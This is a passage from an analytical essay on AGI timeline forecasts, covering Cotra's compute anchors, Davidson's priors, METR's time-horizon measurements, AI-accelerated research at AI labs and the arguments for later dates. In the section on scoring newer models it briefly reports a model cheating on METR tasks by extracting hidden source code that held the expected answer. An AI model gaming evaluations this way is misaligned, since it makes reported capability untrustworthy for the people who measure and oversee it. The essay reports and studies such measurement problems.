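- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.
- The price of computation would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

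Combining these projections with the anchors gave about an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The probability rises more slowly after mid-century because the projected growth reaches its limits, and because Cotra gave a 10% weight to the possibility that the model would require more computation than any of the anchors estimate.

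### Which assumptions carried the date

The extreme anchors had little influence on the report's median forecast. The anchors can still seem the weakest part of the report, because their middle values span 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and it is fair to question whether early animal evolution is relevant to AI computing. Adding up the weights from the smallest computing requirement to the largest gives 30% before the medium-horizon anchor and 60% after it, so the median falls inside that anchor. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the result.

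The growth rates matter more, because they compound. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply out to growth in effective compute, which counts both computing power and better algorithms, of about 2.5 times a year. The middle of the medium-horizon anchor is 11 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training run. At 2.5 times a year, crossing that distance from 2020 takes 28 years and ends in 2048. (This is a rough reconstruction. It ignores the spread within each anchor, the limits on growth, and the faster build-up that Cotra expected before 2025.)

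Actual growth was much faster. Astral Codex Ten cites a report card by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and found that effective compute had grown 10.7 times a year. At that rate, the same 11 orders of magnitude would take under 11 years, ending in 2031. The faster growth alone moves the date 17 years earlier, with the anchors unchanged. Astral Codex Ten puts the growth that Cotra expected at 3.6 times a year, which would give 2040. That figure may include the early build-up, but on either estimate of expected growth, the forecast was far too slow.

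Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the measured figure was 200%. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition systems and found that the computation needed to match a 2012 result had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers had aimed directly at that benchmark, which they could not do for a transformative model. Her reasoning was sensible, but later work showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones where the simple gains are gone. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her forecasting model, and that many readers would want to change the number.

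### The critics, and what became of their objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, attacked the whole method in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, just as extrapolating from engines in 1900 would not have told anyone how to build an aeroplane. He argued that if current methods would take until the 2050s, people would find better ones sooner. Astral Codex Ten noted in 2022 that he offered few numbers, apart from a not entirely serious even-odds bet on 2030.

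Cotra had already conceded part of this in her report. She thought her model understated the chance of transformative AI by later dates, since researchers would probably have found alternatives to scaling up the methods of 2020 by then, and overstated the chance by early dates, since regulation and other obstacles would get in the way. Yudkowsky was right that the date was too late, but so far this is because deep learning improved faster than Cotra assumed, not because a new approach replaced it, which was the reason he stressed.

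The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model depended mostly on one assumption, that computation would keep getting cheaper. With enough cheap computation, even an absurd method such as rerunning evolution eventually works. He added in passing that the forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper about image classifiers, and this turned out to be the better criticism. Marius Hobbhahn, who also guessed that algorithms would improve faster, pointed out that Cotra had entered the key growth rates as single values instead of ranges. This made the final curve too narrow and hid how much depended on those values.

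David Roodman's main complaint, summarised in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, was about how the report combines its anchors. The anchors are competing accounts of one quantity, so at most one can be right. Averaging over them is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but the weights come from Cotra's intuition, so the resulting 47% is no more objective than the weights.

The framework also had strong defenders. One reviewer, commenting under Cotra's post, compared it to a climate model and thought all discussion of AI dates should start from it. The reviewer thought it assumed very little, because someone who believes data is the real bottleneck can enter a higher requirement and a slower rate of improvement. But this flexibility also means the framework can produce almost any date, and people mostly repeated the one from the default settings.

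### Cotra's revisions from 2022 to 2026

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her own median for transformative AI to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She changed her forecast because she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, had come to think that training on short horizons might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. She still listed regulation, the huge investment required and the difficulty of turning capability into economic impact as reasons for later dates.

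These probabilities rise unevenly, by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 and then by one point a year during the 2040s. Someone who held these views and reached 2040 without transformative AI would have to give it only a 20% chance of arriving in the following decade. The slowdown may have a reason, for instance that spending cannot keep rising at the same pace, but round numbers given from intuition are often uneven in this way. A comparison table by Epoch AI lists 2077 as the year by which Cotra gave a 90% chance, so in 2022 she still put about 30% on transformative AI arriving between 2050 and 2077.

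By 2026 Cotra was working at METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and was making forecasts for single years. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence she also gave a 5% chance to AI that dominates top human experts, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as AI at least as good as the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Her outlook had clearly changed since her 2020 report, which gave transformative AI, a different milestone, only an 8% chance of arriving in the decade to 2030.

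Within two months, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) described even those forecasts as much too conservative on software engineering. In the summer, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) returned to her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She had thought the prediction had clearly failed, but found the case more ambiguous when she looked into it.

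The anchors still have some use. If effective compute has grown by a factor of 10.7 a year since GPT-3, it passed the middle of the lifetime anchor in about 2024. No system from that year changed the world as the Industrial Revolution did, which is evidence against that anchor, though Cotra had given it a weight of only 5%. At the same rate, effective compute would pass the short-horizon anchor in about 2028. Astral Codex Ten argues that this anchor has already been refuted, because AI systems can now do tasks that take people hours and are still not AGI. That seems premature. METR measures the length of the tasks a finished system can do, whereas Cotra's horizon is how long training has to wait for feedback. The largest systems have also probably not yet reached the amount of computation the anchor requires.

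So the 2050 date no longer follows from Cotra's own method. Crox used the measured growth rates to rerun a later model by Davidson, which adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development, and the median moved from 2043 to 2030. The new date agrees with what forecasters currently expect, but nobody can check it against outcomes until the early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten treats the result as a sign that the approach was sound and only an input was wrong, which may be true but has not yet been shown. Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to stress-test influential models of this type and compare them with outcomes as they come in. The early error in estimating algorithmic progress shows why that would help.

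### Seventy years of failed attempts

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) estimates the chance of AGI in the coming years without estimating what AGI requires. Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting usually taken as the start of AI research. Each year this person learns how much effort went into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet, but hears nothing about what the systems can do. Davidson then calculated the chance of AGI that this person should give for the coming years.

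Tom Davidson treated each year of AI research as a trial with some fixed but unknown chance of producing AGI. The simplest way to estimate that chance is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures and no successes. Counting from 1956, the rule implies a 20% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd for an ambitious research project.

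Davidson's remedy was to choose a lower starting chance. If the first trial has chance 1/m, then after n failures the next has chance 1/(m + n). The chance that it fails too is (m + n − 1)/(m + n). To find the chance of k failures in a row, multiply k such fractions, with n rising by one each time. Every numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves:

P(at least one success in k trials) = 1 − (m + n − 1)/(m + n + k − 1)

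The choice of m matters most, and Davidson looked at how often comparable things happen. Eleven successful scientific and technological projects had taken a median of 75 years, though this list excludes failures. Notable mathematical conjectures each have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. Developments that transform work and society are rare enough to suggest a chance below 1 in 130. None of these closely matches AGI, and Davidson called all the arguments fairly weak. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central value.

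With m = 300, n = 64 failed years by 2020 and k = 16 years to 2036, the formula gives 1 − 363/379, or 4.2%, the same as in Davidson's report. Updating it to 2026 means n = 70, and there are 49 years left until 2075. The result is 1 − 369/418, or about 12%. Other starting values give:

| Chance in the first year | By 2036, seen from 2020 | By 2050, seen from 2026 | By 2075, seen from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
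| 1 in 100 | 8.9% | 12% | 22% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% | 6% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 2% | 4% |

With m = 300, seventy years without success lower the yearly chance of AGI only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Someone who thinks AGI very unlikely this century must have thought it extremely hard from the start, because the failures since the 1950s are not a strong enough argument by themselves. Seen from 2026, the central version does not reach a 50% chance of AGI for another 369 years.

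### Counting effort instead of years

A year when thousands of people work on AI should probably count for more than a year when only a few dozen do. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI, measured in researcher-years. He set the starting chance so that the new definition would make no difference if AI research grew at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. He then used the number of papers to estimate that the field was actually growing at about 11% a year.

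At 11% growth, each calendar year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as at 4.3%. Scaling n and k in the formula by that factor gives roughly 159 failures by 2020 and 40 further trials by 2036. The chance of AGI by 2036 then rises from 4% to 8%, in line with Davidson's result, and the chance by 2075 rises from 12% to about 20%. But the 2075 figure requires research to keep growing at 11% for another 49 years, to about 170 times as many researchers as today. If the number of researchers stayed at today's level, each year would contain fewer 1% increases than the last. Total research would rise only about sixfold by 2075, and the chance would be about 8%, lower than when counting years alone.

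The near-term chance rises again when Davidson counts trials by computation, with each trial being a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to train an AI system. He assumed that doubling all past research contributes as much toward AGI as about five doublings of computation, based on the same image-recognition results that Cotra used. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 7% if the largest training run costs $100 million by that year, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. The estimate rose to 15% after he added versions based on Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors, some of which start counting only recently and so include few failures.

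Davidson's overall estimate gave equal starting weight to versions of his model based on years, on researchers and on computation, and 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built. He then reduced the weight of any version that had made AGI likely before 2020. This produced an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35% for 2100. Counting years alone gives 18% by 2100, so the more elaborate versions hardly change the chance by then, though they roughly double it in the near term.

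In 2022, Epoch AI collected reviewers' judgements of five models. The reviewers trusted Cotra's model more than Davidson's, giving them weights of 0.50 and 0.28. The weighted average gave a 27% chance by 2050 and 54% by 2100. Its median was 2089, so 2050 was not an accurate summary of the models' forecasts even before the measurements of recent years.

### A starting point that leaves out the evidence

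A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, Epoch AI's guide to the method, went too far in calling it useless for lacking a clear-cut "first trial" to which anyone could assign a sensible chance. Davidson showed that starting the count in 2000 or 1945 instead of 1956 changes the central result by less than a percentage point. He also tested a version in which AGI requires several steps in sequence. Its yearly chance of AGI was much lower in the early decades, but after about 50 years it stayed within a factor of two of the simple version's, as long as the number of remaining steps was treated as unknown.

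The main difficulty with Davidson's framework is that it leaves out what people can now say about the remaining steps to AGI. It imagines a person in isolation who does not know whether AI systems can hold a conversation or write software, which people in 2026 do know. Davidson wrote that where progress towards a goal is measurable, extrapolating it can be more practical than a calculation like his. The framework also handles rapid progress strangely. His lower spending assumption implied that the largest training run would use about 2,200 times as much computation in 2036 as in 2020. Actual growth of 3.6 times a year, the rate in the data that Crox used, produces that increase in six years. Most people would take this as a reason to expect AGI sooner, but in Davidson's framework the same six years also add a long run of failed trials, which count as evidence against early success.

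The 12% probability of AGI by 2075 is still useful as a starting point before considering evidence from AI systems. If someone accepts it and then judges recent progress to be ten times more likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2075 than in one where it doesn't, the odds rise from 12:88 to 120:88, or a probability of about 58%. A factor of three gives 29%, and a factor of thirty gives 80%. Davidson's method cannot determine the right factor, which depends on how much can be learned from recent systems about the distance left to AGI.

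## The case that AGI will arrive well before 2050

People who expect AGI in the late 2020s or the 2030s think that recent systems are strong evidence of how much progress is still needed. In 2023 the best AI system had about an even chance of completing a programming task that takes a person three or four minutes. Three years later, the best system had the same chance on tasks that take two working days. These forecasters argue that anyone who expects AGI after 2050 has to explain why such growth would stop or slow drastically. Many add that AI has started to speed up AI research, so the growth could get faster still.

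### How METR measures a time horizon

The first argument relies heavily on METR's measurements of AI systems' time horizons. A *time horizon* is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the time horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called METR's series the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

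METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score.
2. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates.
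3. It runs the AI system six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs.

The curve is a logistic one, which can be written as

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The time horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are and not how long the system runs, since AI agents usually finish much faster than people. It is also an average over very uneven results. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

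In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons with a larger set of 228 tasks:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 hours |
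| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 hours |

In March, METR corrected an error that had made some recent values too high. It measured Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on five of those.

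The measured growth rate depends on the start date and the set of tasks. The horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The old task set gave 109 days for the period since 2024. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. That would shift a long-range forecast by only 1.2 doublings, or five to eight months. An error in the doubling time would matter far more, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had introduced one by using stronger professionals to time the harder tasks.

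Newer models are also harder to score. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating. A METR update from November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described the relevant abilities as improving fast and getting harder to measure. So the most-cited evidence for early AGI has become less precise for the newest models, where forecasters most want to extend the trend.

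### From 16 hours to a year of work

If the horizon doubles every d months, then after m months it is

16 hours × 2^(m/d)

A full-time working year has about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long as 16 hours, or almost exactly seven doublings. Counting from May 2026:

- At 4 months per doubling, seven doublings take 28 months and end in September 2028.
- At 7 months per doubling, they take 49 months and end in June 2030.

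The horizon would take until 2050 to reach a working year only if each doubling took about 40 months, nearly six times as long as at the slower of these two rates. Requiring a longer horizon does not change the date much. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach a 40-year career, or 80,000 hours, in 2033. People who trust the trend therefore find mid-century dates hard to justify.

But the calculation extends the trend to tasks 125 times longer than those METR can measure reliably, and no one has timed people on a suitable set of year-long tasks. It also uses a 50% success rate and covers mainly software. METR prefers an exponential curve because it fitted the data to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, and because there has been no sign of a slowdown. But the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, so the fit cannot show whether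 growth will level off before the horizon reaches a year. That depends partly on whether the supply of chips, power and money keeps growing.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) breaks the growth of effective compute into three factors. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms need about a third as much computation for the same result. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to a tenfold increase a year. That is close to the measured rate that invalidated Cotra's 2050 date. AI that does research could speed up the improvement in algorithms, and the better AI that results could speed it up again.

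Suppose such a loop makes each doubling of the time horizon take 10% less time than the one before, and the first takes four months. Seven doublings then take 21 months instead of 28. If the pattern never broke, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months. This is *hyperbolic* growth, in which the growth rate itself rises. Genewein and colleagues note that in real systems, friction usually slows such growth long before it approaches infinity, but nobody knows where that would happen in AI research.

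*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, most of them from leading AI companies and universities. Seventeen of them described roughly the same path, in which AI first helps people to program, then takes over parts of AI research and finally runs whole research cycles. They disagreed about how fast this would happen, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. The sample is small and self-selected. The team invited 182 people, some of whom it found because they had published on the subject.

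Since those interviews, the companies have released figures about their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

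Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff from August to October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's benchmark index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimates more broadly that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it used to. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's range for this estimate is 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. On a simple reading, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

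If this doubling applied to the whole field and to every ability that AGI requires, it would halve the wait. Someone who in 2026 expected AGI in 2050, assuming progress would continue at the old pace, would have to move the date to 2038. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the date would fall between 2034 and about 2044. This argument is more modest than the one about a self-reinforcing loop because it requires no further acceleration.

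The doubling may not apply so widely. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR also warned, as Infobae reports, that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. At OpenAI, the change looks much smaller. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives OpenAI's figure for frontier progress since August 2025 as 16.4 index points a year. That is 17% higher than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index, but a general doubling of the pace should still be easy to see.

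Employees' own reports are weaker evidence. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak support. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge such effects on their own work. A twelvefold gain on some tasks can also mean only a twofold gain overall, if the remaining tasks take as long as before.

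None of this is a self-sustaining loop yet. Most of the gain at Anthropic comes from AI that assists researchers, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. At OpenAI, specialists in safety and in the later stages of training said people came up with all the main ideas behind its recent GPT-6 models, while some who work on initial training said they had developed certain solutions with AI. The loop these forecasters expect would require AI to supply most of the ideas as well, or to find so many small improvements that ideas mattered less.

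### The dates and the events they refer to

Few of the early dates are for AGI itself. For example, OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for building an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning and alignment, which covers only one occupation.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, forecasts when AI will be able to fully automate AI research and when it will match the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of full automation of AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He presents this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project, implying that its figure is higher. Unless someone tries to slow AI down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to full automation existed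 by the end of 2028.

The scenario's accuracy so far depends on the measure. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the acceleration of research at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. But in the scenario, systems would by now be doing tasks several months long, well beyond any time horizon METR has measured.

In July 2026, users of Metaculus, a website where volunteers compete to make accurate forecasts, expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The weak version requires a single system that can pass a Turing test, do well on two written tests and learn an old video game. The stronger one also requires skill with robots. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait on questions of this kind had shrunk from 50 years to about five by 2025. The date for weakly general AI then moved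 later between 2025 and 2026, although AI systems kept improving. This may reflect the wording of the question more than the state of the technology, because companies have little reason to build one system that meets this particular list of conditions.

### Success on measured tasks and success at work

Forecasters who expect AGI later reply that METR measures the kind of work AI does best, and METR largely agrees. Its tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. AI also does worse when people judge its work as a whole. The professionals METR timed for comparison had no background knowledge for each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours, and someone who knew the project might need far less time.

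METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons in these areas differed greatly in length but followed similar exponential trends. If they all keep growing at a similar rate, the areas with shorter horizons are only some years behind, which supports the early view. But AGI has to cover most or all areas, so a stall in some of them would support later dates.

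Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with AI performance inside AI companies. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that extend METR's trend from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long. A constant gap would not be a strong argument that AGI will take until mid-century, as Naam partly concedes, because it equals a little over five doublings, or about two to three years of progress. More importantly, he claims that the gap is widening.

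OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Fitting the logistic curve above to the two figures for each month, and treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time to double | Reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months | late 2030 |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | about 2046 |

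The same data can therefore support a date near 2030 or one near mid-century, depending on how reliable the AI has to be. The later date is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the agents had succeeded on 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the steeper curve would imply that the 80% horizon doubled in under eight months. OpenAI's staff may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress. In METR's own tests, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Naam is right to focus on reliability, but seven months of data from one company cannot yet outweigh several years of faster growth on METR's tasks.

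### What would move these forecasters to mid-century

A few disappointing months would not be enough to push the forecast date for AGI to 2050. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought very fast progress might bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. METR's estimate for GPT-5 that month was a little over two hours, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than its historical rate. Claude Opus 4.6 then passed eight hours in February 2026, so the very fast case was about six months too early. A delay to 2050 would require a far larger slowdown, in which the time horizon takes years to double, as measured on new tasks long enough to test the best systems.

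To accept later dates, these forecasters would also have to see AI take over much more of AI research without making it faster. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI late should revise their forecasts if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. If AI passed both tests and the pace of improvement still fell back to its earlier rate, that could count against early dates, because something other than research labour would be limiting progress. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that shortages of data or energy will slow progress before 2030.

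If AGI didn't arrive, the passage of time alone would eventually push a forecaster's median date later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2035, a 15% chance between 2035 and 2050, and a 15% chance later or never. If 2035 passes without AGI, the last two outcomes are equally likely, so the person's median becomes 2050 without any change in their original beliefs.

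## The case that AGI or its full effects will take until mid-century or longer

Most people who expect a later date accept that AI has improved quickly on tests. Some think current systems lack abilities that more training of the same kind will not supply. Others think whole jobs, especially physical ones, are much harder than any test so far. Still others expect very capable AI fairly soon but think firms and institutions will need decades to make full use of it, which would delay AGI's effects but not AGI itself.

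### Abilities that language models may lack

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a mathematical reason to doubt language models. A model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model never recovers, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

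(1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 1%, that is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000.

This argument has not held up well. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate AI answers to thousands of text-based tasks from an official US catalogue of occupations. Across 41 models, 60% of the answers were good enough to use without edits, and making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. If errors compounded as in LeCun's formula, and the longer task had ten times as many steps, success would fall from 60% to 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Longer tasks may not have that many dependent steps, and the sample favours language models because it included only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that AI would cut the time needed by at least 10%. Still, the predicted drop is about nine times the observed one. Current models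 also often correct their own mistakes, which the formula does not allow for.

In September 2026 the French publication Alliancy reported that LeCun still considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His view implies that AGI will arrive after 2050 only if a better method would take decades to find, and he is working on alternatives himself.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that such systems are too unreliable for work where mistakes matter. His claim in the 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that progress was stalling now looks wrong. Epoch AI reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to about 41% in roughly the year to the end of 2025. In September 2026 Epoch AI declared the hardest tier saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

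Marcus's point about reliability has lasted better. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper, co-written by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, that recommends measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability lags behind. Mertens and colleagues' data give an idea of how long the lag could last. In late 2025 the best models failed on just under 30% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and the failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continued, it would reach:

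- 1% between about 2036 and 2039
- 0.1% between about 2044 and 2049

This is a crude extrapolation. Human raters disagree too much to measure a failure rate of 0.1%, and many employees make mistakes more often than that. But for work that does need such reliability, steady improvement at a pace that looks fast today would not reach it until close to mid-century.

The same improvement looks much faster when expressed as task length. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than most of METR's estimates. Success rates hardly fall as these tasks get longer, so a small improvement lets models complete much longer tasks at the same success rate. A short doubling time for task length is therefore weak evidence that failures will soon become rare.

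Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AI agents could not yet replace an employee or intern (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He said this was because they lacked intelligence, could not handle enough kinds of input, could not use a computer properly and did not remember what people told them. He expected these problems to take about a decade to solve, an estimate he based on intuition and some 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

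Some of this was already out of date or soon would be. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025, according to Epoch AI. The programmer Simon Willison agreed with Karpathy that agents able to learn on the job and replace people would not arrive in 2025, but said that very good coding agents already existed. By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

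Of the missing abilities Karpathy lists, learning on the job has held up best as an objection. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory in Hendrycks and colleagues' test, and an assistant that doesn't retain what it learned the day before is a poor substitute for an experienced employee. But Karpathy thinks the problem can be solved, and his ten-year forecast ends around 2035. His view supports the claim that AI lacks important abilities, but not the claim that AGI will take until 2050.

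Lists of abilities AI lacks have a poor record as forecasts. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* notes that Frey and Osborne's 2013 study of jobs at risk assumed automation would depend on programmers planning for every contingency. Machine learning removed that requirement. A list can still be right about what AI needs, but it gives little idea of how long the work will take.

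### Whole jobs and physical work

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they did, a prediction he has since withdrawn. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. Karpathy thinks this is because recognising things in images is only part of a messy job that also involves dealing with patients.

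*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), the best-known case for such timelines, bases its forecast on this difference between tasks and jobs. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, gave a median of about 20 years, or 2045, for the full automation of remote work, meaning everything that people can do from home. He gave a 30% chance that this would happen by 2035. His median for American growth of more than 5% a year was later, at roughly 2055 to 2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, which covers a discussion released in March 2025.

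Erdil distrusts benchmarks as a measure of distance to this goal, so he extrapolates revenue:

1. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages. That makes about $7.4 trillion a year.
2. The American economy is about a quarter of the world's, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.
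3. If the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years.
4. Such growth usually slows. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, and then its growth rate fell tenfold after the dotcom boom.

He therefore assumes that Nvidia's growth rate falls by about 30% each time its revenue doubles, and argues that allowing for any slowdown puts the date decades away.

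The slowdown has not happened so far. Fortune reported that Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to July 2026 was $96.2 billion, up 106% in a year. Annualized, the increase is almost $200 billion, compared with the $80 billion a year that Erdil observed. In the table, his calculation starts again from the new figure.

| Nvidia's growth after July 2026 | Yearly revenue in mid-2030 | Reaches $20 trillion |
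|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | $6.2 trillion | 2032 |
| Growth rate falls 10% with each doubling | $4.3 trillion | 2034 |
| Growth rate falls 30% with each doubling | $2.6 trillion | 2042 |
| Adds $200 billion every year | $1.2 trillion | about 2125 |

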